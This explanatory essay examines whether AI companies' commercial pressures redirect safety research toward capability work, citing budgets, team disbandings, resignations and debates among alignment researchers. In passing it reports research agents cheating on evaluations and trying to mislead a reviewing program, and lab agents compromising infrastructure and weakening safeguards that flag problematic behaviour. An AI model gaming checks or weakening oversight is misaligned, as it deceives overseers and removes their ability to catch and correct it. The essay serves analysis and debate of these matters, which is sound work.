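The agents are best at work with a clear goal and weakest at deciding what is worth doing, which is a problem for the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. If alignment research needs more of that judgement than capability research does, today's agents will speed up capability research more. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some serious faults may appear only when a model works for days.

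### Can alignment keep up?

Suppose that, at today's pace, capability research would produce a dangerous system in five years, while alignment research would need eight years to make that system safe. If automation makes both four times as fast, capability research will take 1.25 years and alignment research will take two, so alignment will still be late. Alignment will finish first only if automation speeds it up more than 1.6 times as much as it speeds up capability research. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever alignment starts out behind. Speeding up both equally would also leave governments less time to respond.

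In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic defended the plan with an argument by induction. Each generation of AI must not take over, and must be useful and trustworthy enough to help secure the next. If today's models meet both conditions and every generation helps its successor meet them, people never have to solve alignment for superintelligence in advance or align a vastly more capable system on their own.

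Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a small example of one such step, but a fairly easy one, because the two models scored 156 and 158 on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used. The argument also depends on every step succeeding. If ten generations each had an independent 95% chance of securing the next, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a fault that one generation misses can pass into the training of the next.

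Ngo objects that there is no reliable signal of how close failure is. The induction is safe only if someone can recognise the generation at which to stop, and the available measurements are poor at identifying it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, and there is no way to tell from the count how much cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

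Marks could point to OpenAI's experience in 2026 as evidence that companies do get warnings. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls. But in October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. These incidents gave the company a reason to act, but it could not tell from them how close its systems were to an irreversible failure, so Ngo's objection stands. However, the objection applies to any plan under which companies keep building more capable models, even if people do all the alignment research. It counts against automating alignment research in particular only if automation makes companies more willing to keep building those models.

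The researcher who had objected to the case for WebGPT, apparently Leo Gao, thinks that making models better at conceptual research is a tenuous route to safety. The models would have to find real advances in alignment, people would have to recognise them, and companies would have to adopt them before the same ability produced equally large advances in capability. Anthropic's experiments don't address this doubt, because their agents worked on faults that people had already defined and learned to measure.

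### Whose work the agents do

No laboratory appears to publish how much of its automated labour goes to alignment and how much to capability. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, such as writing code or analysing experiments, so code for an alignment project and code for a larger model fell into the same category.

OpenAI's November follow-up estimated that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident. This is evidence against the idea that a company under commercial pressure will always cut safety research. But OpenAI described the figure as a proxy for where its researchers directed their effort, and by mid-August its agents were running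 for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of the combined time. If most of the agents were working on capability, alignment's share of all labour could have fallen even as the human workweeks spent on it rose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company divides its computing power. That division is a poor measure of labour because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

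Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

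A separate figure for alignment would be useful mainly in comparison with others. If 20% of a company's researchers worked on alignment but only 5% of its agents did, the company might be assigning agents to more profitable work, or the agents might not yet be much good at alignment. Success rates for each kind of work would help distinguish these explanations. If agents did equally well at both and capability teams still got nearly all of them, the company's priorities would be the likelier explanation. Another check would be to see how a nonprofit with access to the same agents used them. Some projects, such as making a coding agent follow instructions, could be counted as either alignment or capability work, and a company has an obvious reason to count them as alignment.

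An annual average could also hide the decisions that matter most, because companies can reassign automated labour and computing power quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company could move its agents from an alignment project to a product just as quickly in the weeks before a launch.

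## Revenue, launch dates and computing power

Companies had to divide staff and computing power between safety research and products long before they had AI agents to assign. How they divided them could push safety research towards products even if everyone was honest and cared about safety.

### How an honest budget can redirect research

In a hypothetical example, a safety team has four proposals but only enough people and computing power for two. Its managers rate each proposal from 0 to 10 on how much it would improve safety and how much it would improve the company's products.

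| Project | Safety value | Product value |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 8 | 1 |
| Alignment theory | 7 | 0 |
| Preference training, such as RLHF | 6 | 9 |
| Web browsing with quotations | 4 | 8 |

The managers fund the two proposals with the highest scores, where

score = (1 − *w*) × safety value + *w* × product value

and *w* is the weight they give to products, from 0 to 1.

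When *w* is 0, only safety counts, so interpretability (8) and theory (7) score highest. Theory scores 7 − 7*w* and preference training scores 6 + 3*w*, so preference training replaces theory in the top two once *w* passes 0.1. Browsing scores 4 + 4*w* and interpretability scores 8 − 7*w*, so browsing replaces interpretability once *w* passes 4/11, or about 0.36.

| Weight on products | Funded projects | Total safety value | Total product value |
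|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Interpretability, theory | 15 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.36 | Interpretability, preference training | 14 | 10 |
| Above 0.36 | Preference training, browsing | 10 | 17 |

The first switch seems worthwhile, since the team gives up one point of safety for nine points of product value. In the second, it gives up four points of safety for seven of product value. By then the team has lost a third of its original safety value, yet it can truthfully say that every project it funds makes AI safer. Anyone checking its work would need to see the rejected proposals as well as the funded projects to notice the loss.

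An organisation can give products some weight without anyone choosing *w* or writing it down. A research director does this by asking how each project will help the next model, and a researcher does it by dropping an idea because it would probably be refused. Launch dates have a similar effect because a project that finishes a month after a launch can't help that launch. This gives short projects on current models an advantage over long ones on future models.

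The example leaves out several things, most importantly that revenue can enlarge the budget. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and sales pay for a third project. The team then funds preference training, browsing and interpretability, for a total safety value of 18. A nonprofit that cared only about safety but could afford just two projects would get 15. Theory still gets no funding, so a company could do more safety research than the nonprofit yet neglect the same kind of problem every year.

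Real ratings are also much less certain than these. A researcher who expects browsing to win funding has a reason to believe that its safety value is 4 rather than 1, and the dispute over WebGPT shows how much informed people can differ about such ratings. The score does not subtract anything for side effects on capability. It also ignores how projects help one another, such as when preference training gives interpretability researchers a more interesting model to study.

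### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented test of whether budgets work this way. The company presented the team's work as vital, though the work had little obvious product value. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling superintelligent AI.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing power through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,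 was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, 1–2% in the first year would not have broken the promise, although OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total by mid-2024 and 2.5% by mid-2026.

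The team had a four-year goal but had to compete for computing power every three months with projects that could help the next launch. Going by the invented example, such a team will keep losing. But internal politics could also explain the refusals. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources told Kahn that the shortage then got worse, and sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, ordinary budgeting explains at least part of it.

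When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People who resign have reasons to put their own side, but Leike had seen the decisions up close, and Kahn's sources largely supported his account.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that in future safety work they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. This resembles the first switch in the example, where preference training replaces theory. Altman and Brockman gave a scientific reason, that empirical understanding can guide future work, and many alignment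 researchers would agree. A company that wanted safety research to serve its products would make the same change, so we can't infer the motive from the change alone.

### Converted or starved

A company can put safety second in two ways. It can move safety researchers to capability work, or it can deny them resources or break up their teams, so that less safety research gets done. Only the first directly supports the claim that companies turn safety research into capability research. Denying a safety team resources does free computing power for products, but a company that had never hired such a team could have used the same chips for products too.

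The evidence on Superalignment mostly fits the second description. The team published its experiments on weak models supervising stronger ones in December 2023, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. The team seems to have done less of what it set out to do. If the pressure had converted the team, it would have drifted towards projects that managers were happier to fund.

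It is less clear what happened to the staff afterwards. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts, which could mean safety work in other teams or capability work. Some researchers soon left the company. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including John Schulman and Jeff Wu, who both helped write the 2022 plan for automating alignment research. Some of the effort moved to a competitor when Leike joined Anthropic.

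A list of the 25 people and their next projects would show how much safety research turned into capability research, but OpenAI has not published one. Even with the list, some cases would be hard to classify. For example, a researcher who moved from studying superintelligence to making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests would still be doing safety work, but of a kind the company needed for its product.

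### More teams come to an end

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, former member Richard Ngo gave the team's end as the main reason for leaving OpenAI. Ngo could have stayed, but with much less freedom to choose research. This is first-hand evidence that breaking up a team can change what its members can work on, even if they keep their jobs.

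OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months, from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments.

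It is doubtful how much this team had to do with alignment research. Platformer described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Ropek quoted a more technical description from OpenAI, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people promoting a mission could hardly replace Superalignment, a laboratory group of 25 working on a technical problem, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called the team its successor. The team's end may show that OpenAI cared less about explaining its mission, but it is weak evidence about alignment research, and there is no sign that the members moved to capability work.

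A larger reorganisation followed in the summer of 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

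Both sides could be right, because safety staff can influence a model more easily while it is still in development, but find it harder to stop a launch when they report to the person responsible for the model. In the invented example, the merger could give products more weight in safety decisions, or safety more weight in product decisions. Records of which projects the safety teams started and dropped after the merger, and how often they delayed a launch, would help to show which effect was larger.

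In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

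Reorganisations are common at OpenAI and not confined to safety, though critics often present these events as a single pattern of decline. Its product chief, the head of its video service Sora and its technology chief for business customers all left on one day in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered changes in the revenue team as well as the exits of Heidecke, Achiam and two other people who worked on safety or ethics. Showing that safety suffered more than the rest of the company would require comparing how often safety teams and other teams lost staff or closed. OpenAI's estimate that its safety work grew substantially in 2026 is also some evidence against a steady decline, although total effort can grow while the number of independent teams falls.

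### Launch dates

If a safety team uses 5% of a company's chips, everyone else has slightly less computing power. But when a safety review delays a launch by a month, the company loses a month of revenue from the whole model and gives its rivals a month to catch up. Managers might therefore accept a fairly large safety team as long as it does not delay launches. On this reasoning, commercial pressure should fall hardest on safety work done after a model is finished but before it is released.

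David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026.

Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards.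 He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). That delay shows that safety concerns can postpone a launch, but it doesn't refute a complaint about the usual pace. A better test would be how many weeks safety staff had to examine each of the 12 models, and whether that time shrank as the models became more dangerous.

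Robinson was in a very good position to see whether launch dates squeezed safety reviews. His complaint has less bearing on alignment research, because staff who rush a safety report are still doing safety work. It does support the first step in turning safety research into capability research, in which the needs of the next product decide how safety staff spend their time.

### What resignations can show

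People with inside knowledge rarely speak publicly except when they resign, and not everyone who resigns is free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the rule existed. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

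Money can also lead people to doubt those who do speak out. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers wanted anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they had owned and sold, 爱范儿 reported. Being wealthy makes it easier to leave and speak out, but it doesn't make a person's criticism wrong.

People also leave for different reasons, so a simple count of resignations is misleading. Leike named computing power and products, and only his statement is direct evidence of how a company divided its research budget. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's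 *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

### Production work at Anthropic

Sam Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, has described the same choices. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he considered production-facing alignment work, which is done on models that customers use and usually makes those models more valuable. He wrote that it often "funges with capabilities work", because the company can assign researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety to do it instead.

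In the invented example, preference training had a safety value of 6. If a product team would have achieved 5 of those points anyway, the safety team adds only 1 point by taking on the project and gives up the 7 that theory would have provided. The first switch then reduces safety by 6 points, although comparing the projects' total values suggests a loss of only 1. A company that rates projects by their total benefit will keep assigning its safety researchers to work that it would have done without them.

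Marks nevertheless thinks that many safety researchers should spend time on production systems. They may find simple improvements that others miss, such as fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. They learn how language models generalise from their training, which can inform longer-term research. They also practise putting safety methods into a real system, so the company can adopt new methods quickly and correctly when it needs them. He suggests that people choose according to their comparative advantage, and that those who can do both kinds of work rotate between them.

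This is a good case for some production work, and rotation would limit the risk that researchers lose sight of other problems. But it depends on researchers rotating back. If a launch is always a few months away, there will always be a reason to keep an experienced researcher on the production model for one more cycle. The dates on which Anthropic's safety researchers joined and left production projects would show whether rotation works in practice.

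Marks also proposes a test of motive that others could use. He asks how he would feel if every AI developer could read his research. If he would welcome that, he probably isn't doing the research mainly to help Anthropic win. He now publishes less, partly for commercial reasons, which is awkward by this test, and he admits that it may be "a bad sign for whether that work is well-targeted". One of his favourite policy proposals would require laboratories to devote substantial computing power to research they make public.

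Ngo thought the difficulty in publishing was closely related to the problem with the whole approach. Marks had compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their side fight. Ngo liked the comparison and replied that such engineers would have a lot of trouble publishing too. The comparison shows how a sincere safety project can become a trade secret, but not that the project was a mistake, since better targeting might save civilians.

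Marks finds Anthropic's leaders responsive, and thinks gathering better evidence about risks matters much more than pressuring them. This differs sharply from Leike's account of OpenAI. But a company can be responsive to every request and still shape the research through what staff choose to ask for. Marks also expects employees to lose influence rapidly as AI does more of the research. If he is right, a company will later find it easier to put more weight on products, because it will have fewer employees whose objections matter.

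### Problems that customers can see

If companies will pay for production work anyway, safety researchers might do more good by choosing problems that companies ignore. The commenter Raemon made this argument about legible (easily recognised) problems, drawing on an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. Customers complain when a chatbot ignores their instructions, which gives its maker a reason to fix that, but they are much less likely to complain that a future model might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

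OpenAI's early product safety work illustrates how visible problems attract staff. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that the company began some of it to stop users generating pornography with its models, especially through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. A team called Safety Systems later took over building guardrails and monitoring for products. Most alignment researchers at the company saw this work as a step towards safeguards against far worse dangers. They may have been right, but OpenAI had enough reason to do the work even without those dangers.

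An example shows why Raemon sees so little gain in solving visible problems early. Suppose a fault will block a launch until someone spends six months fixing it. If safety researchers fix it in advance, the company launches six months sooner and also reaches its next, more dangerous model sooner. If they leave it alone, the company has to stop and spend the six months itself when it finds the fault. The world has the same amount of time to benefit from the fix either way, but in the second case the safety researchers have also had six months to work on a problem that nobody else was working on.

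Research on hidden problems may well fail, but Raemon thinks that even knowing which approaches failed would be useful later. Raemon therefore expects commercially useful safety work to be worse than useless unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise. Possible reasons include the work's effect on a company's culture, or an overhang, in which unused room for fast progress builds up until someone exploits it all at once.

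Suppose, for example, that a fault takes four years to fix, the company notices it in year 2, and a system in which it would be disastrous arrives in year 5. If governments would halt development in year 2 until the fault was fixed, starting early would not improve safety. If they would not halt it until year 8, safety researchers who start in year 0 would finish a year before the system arrives, while a company that starts in year 2 would finish a year after. The early start could also make the system arrive sooner, but only a speedup of more than a year would cancel the benefit.

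The reply seems right about the strong version of the argument. No government has shown that it would reliably stop AI development for as long as a difficult alignment problem takes to solve. The same commenter accepts that visible problems still attract money and sometimes cause delays. Making a hidden problem visible can be especially valuable, because others will then start to work on it. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers could draw others to the problem even if it offers no solution.

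Nobody can easily tell whether research on hidden problems is succeeding. Marks thinks that practical applications are a good way to separate real insights from illusory ones, and that researchers who rely on their own sense of progress are liable to fall for intellectual fads. If so, a project's product value is partly evidence that its safety value is real, and an organisation that gave products no weight would need some other way to check. In the invented example, the managers gave theory a 7 for safety, which is probably the rating they would find hardest to defend.

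## Hiring, prestige and the arguments researchers give

Managers can only fund the projects that researchers propose, and researchers mostly propose what they already believe in. A company might therefore change safety research without changing its budget, through the people it attracts and what they come to believe while working there. Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, makes the fullest case that this happened. In its subtitle, *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, "pessimization" is Ngo's word for bringing about the opposite of one's stated goal. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, and much of his evidence comes from what he saw there, including in himself.

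### How beliefs follow the job

Ngo summed up the mechanism in a reply to a commenter. People want to work somewhere prestigious that pays well, and once there they tend to do things that people there approve of. This can happen without managers ordering it or anyone lying.

Alignment researchers still need reasons for their projects, but Ngo thinks these became too easy to find. Researchers came to justify a project by how much better it would make the arrival of advanced AI go. That means comparing the world with the project to the world without it, and nobody can observe both. The future could also go in so many ways that someone who wants to do a project can nearly always think of one in which it helps. Researchers who want a chatbot to be good for safety may never find out that it isn't, whereas a laboratory test would show a chemist that a reaction doesn't work.

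Ngo thinks colleagues rarely pointed out bad reasoning because they were too afraid of criticising powerful people and too committed to assuming good faith. He includes himself as an example. Before ChatGPT was released, Adam Shimi raised the subject of criticising AI companies in a forum post, and Ngo voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague had kept some of its ideas about language models unpublished, thinks the effect extends beyond the reasons people give to what they believe. In his view, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and few knowingly decide to help kill everyone for money. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because it also makes them better at justifying the work.

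If Kulveit is right, asking laboratory staff whether they believe in their work tells us little. Sam Marks of Anthropic similarly warns job candidates that staff at AI developers may overstate how much good a job would do, and suggests talking the decision over with thoughtful people who work elsewhere. But not everyone chooses the job that pays most. One commenter could probably earn ten times as much in a capability job, but has turned that down because they do not want to die.

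### From the hard problem to a bigger model

In the discussion, Ngo described how scaling up language models came to count as work for alignment. He started with research on the hard problem itself, such as Paul Christiano's theory of iterated amplification, developed before Christiano joined OpenAI, and the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on RLHF to make later research on the hard problem possible. Dario Amodei then scaled up language models, which would make work like Christiano's possible.

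Each step made some sense given the one before. But people began to treat RLHF as a central example of alignment research, and then Amodei as a central example of someone who cares about alignment. Ngo calls this history "very stylized", but it does explain how a project can get further from its goal without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that larger models make RLHF research succeed, and a 30% chance that successful RLHF research leads to progress on the hard problem. Scaling then has a 15% chance of helping with the hard problem by this route, but is almost certain to make AI more capable.

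The safety case for GPT-2 and GPT-3 followed this pattern. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, as she reports in *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", so that people could give it feedback on those subjects. He also argued that nobody knew what artificial general intelligence would look like, so researchers should practise on systems that presented some of the same difficulties. Geoffrey Irving gives a more practical account in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. His team struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger.

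Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Ngo understands that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China as well as to help safety researchers.

The safety researchers disagreed about scaling. Irving supported it, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed the strategy inside the company. He did not say so publicly. Ngo searched for criticism Christiano had made of OpenAI while he worked there and found only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran. People who admired Christiano's forecasts could easily take his presence as support for everything OpenAI did. Mallaby's book lists him among those who favoured aggressive scaling. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

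Marks thinks the bet on language models turned out fairly well. Current models write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They also help with tasks that no program can score, and mostly don't cause the damage they could. Ngo replied that most of what went better than expected was luck. That seems too dismissive, because some people at DeepMind had argued beforehand that language models were a safer route to advanced AI. But Amodei's case, as Hao reports it, was about giving researchers something to practise on, so later good news about readable reasoning doesn't show that it was sound.

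Irving has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that safety work in laboratories both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for accepting this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### "Someone else will do it"

Suppose three safety-minded teams each have a chatbot ready, and each thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will release one within a year. Holding back seems nearly pointless to each team, but most of that 90% may come from the other two. If companies with no interest in safety have only a 40% chance of releasing one that year, restraint by all three teams would cut the chance of a release from near certainty to 40%. The three teams together can therefore cause most of the risk they fear, even if each is right that its own restraint would achieve little.

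Ngo thinks something like this happened in 2022, when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had alignment researchers building chat assistants. He calls it "a colossal coordination failure". DeepMind kept Sparrow in the laboratory, and Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic feared speeding up the race, though one commenter wanted to hear this from somebody with less at stake. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. This fits the argument that if one company holds back, someone else will go ahead, but OpenAI also had a prominent group of alignment researchers.

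One commenter complained that people apply the argument inconsistently, taking credit for the good they do while treating the harm as something that would have happened anyway. If a rival would have built the same system a year later, the team that built it first is responsible for a year's worth of both the benefit and the harm.

How much restraint could have achieved depends on who else was working on AI. One of Ngo's critics pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities would have carried on. Another guessed that the whole safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, because unrelated organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. Hao takes nearly the opposite view, that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo thinks she underrates how quickly computing was getting cheaper. Even two years would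 be a large effect. Christiano and Oliver Habryka were arguing over only a few weeks, though they were discussing ChatGPT alone.

Ngo's remedy is for people to decide as if they were choosing for a much larger group. They would then be less likely to join an organisation they distrust in the hope of limiting the damage it does. Another commenter pointed out that one of Ngo's critics had in effect used the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. The critic had argued that if everyone who feared AI avoided the laboratories, only people without that fear would build it. The rule helps by making people consider their combined effect, but they still have to estimate how many others would make the same choice and who would take their places.

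### The overhang argument

People worried most about an overhang, or unused room for fast progress, in computing power. Companies might accumulate far more of it than their methods could use, and AI could then improve very suddenly when someone found a better method. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were discussing this possibility in 2008. Later, some people concerned about safety used it as a reason to speed AI up. They reasoned that if researchers took the easy gains early, progress would be slower by the time AI became dangerous.

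Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He wrote that avoiding RLHF would let people underestimate AI for longer and then make them catch up more abruptly. He also preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers starting from lower spending could scale up faster.

Ngo complains that people defended speeding up whichever part of AI development they liked, and assumed that something else would slow progress later. Between them, they argued for better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness. Some safety advocates have also worked to get American visas for AI researchers. If every constraint on progress has someone trying to remove it for the sake of safety, there may be none left.

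One commenter thought Ngo had attacked a weaker argument than the one its defenders hold. In the commenter's account, the defenders always accepted that working faster now would bring dangerous AI sooner, but claimed that developers would reach each level of capability with less computing power and so take longer to reach the next. That extra time would be especially valuable when AI is nearly dangerous, because researchers could study real failures and governments would have something concrete to respond to.

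A simple model makes the trade clear. Suppose that getting from nearly dangerous AI to AI that could take over requires 10 units of computing power, and that the available computing power doubles every year. If companies have *C* units a year when this period begins, it lasts

log₂(1 + 10 ln 2 / *C*) years.

The table compares three invented cases.

| | Dangerous period begins | Computing power at the start | It lasts |
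|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers hold back | Year 2 | 20 units a year | 5 months |
| Researchers push ahead | Now | 5 units a year | 15 months |
| Researchers push ahead and investors respond | Now | 20 units a year | 5 months |

If investors did not respond, pushing ahead would give up 24 quieter months and gain 10 months with nearly dangerous systems. This is worthwhile if a month of work on those systems is worth more than about 2.4 earlier months, a ratio many safety researchers would accept.

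The most serious objection, in the last row, is that impressive systems attract money, some of which buys chips. If a successful demonstration brings in enough hardware before the dangerous period starts, that period will be as short as it would have been with restraint, and it will start two years earlier. The commenter who defended the argument agreed that this could undermine it but had not worked through the details.

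Another commenter replied that a race would have set off a rush for hardware whenever it began, and a steeper one if it began later. Someone else thought that chip factories were already at full capacity, so more money would not produce much more hardware sooner. These replies make the last row less certain. On the other side, Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. Investors clearly responded to something, but the figure can't show how they would have behaved if the race had started later.

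Ngo also thinks the argument fails if AI systems can soon improve their own software very quickly without new hardware, which several prominent safety researchers now consider possible. Defenders can fairly reply that the systems would still improve more slowly on fewer chips. Their argument looks weaker on timing. One commenter expected rapid self-improvement to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware, within two or three years, which would mean that the attempts to use up spare computing power came at nearly the worst time.

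The overhang argument is coherent, but it depended on a forecast of how investors would react to a successful product. Marks, who thinks Christiano's other reasons mostly hold up, now considers the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked". These arguments were also very convenient for a company that wanted to move fast. Sam Altman told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add the computing power that was supposed to be the danger. A colleague of Ngo's, apparently Leo Gao, seems to have objected at the time and remembers saying "i told you so" when the investment in chips came out. So employees could see the flaw in the argument while they worked there. The argument also had support outside the company, since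 Christiano published his overhang case for RLHF two years after leaving OpenAI.

### What DeepMind staff could say

Approval affects what people say as well as what they work on. In a comment on the essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, wrote that the staff checked everything researchers wanted to say in public for secrets and for possible damage to the company's reputation. They aimed for positive attention or none. Someone who caused a controversy could expect a stern email or an unexpected meeting, followed by closer checking.

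The guidance was for researchers to answer questions about the risk of human extinction by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction. They were to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because expert researchers were building it, and then turn to health or climate. The former employee personally thought that DeepMind's main plan for building general AI was dangerous and could plausibly succeed within a short time.

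The former employee blames the resistance on the middle layers of the company, not the top. The people there set the rules for public statements but did not know enough about the technology to see that general AI might come soon and might not be safe. After months of internal persuasion, they discouraged such statements less and the safety team could publish more. Hiring senior people who took the risks seriously, including Irving, also helped, as did a change in public opinion that made supporting safety work good for one's reputation.

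According to Ngo, talk of general AI brought little prestige at DeepMind in 2018. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had started a safety team and a small group trying to build general AI, and both had trouble recruiting. The safety team mostly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. These hires may still have wanted their colleagues' approval, but safety work was a poor way to get it. This complicates the idea that researchers joined laboratories for prestige and used safety as an excuse.

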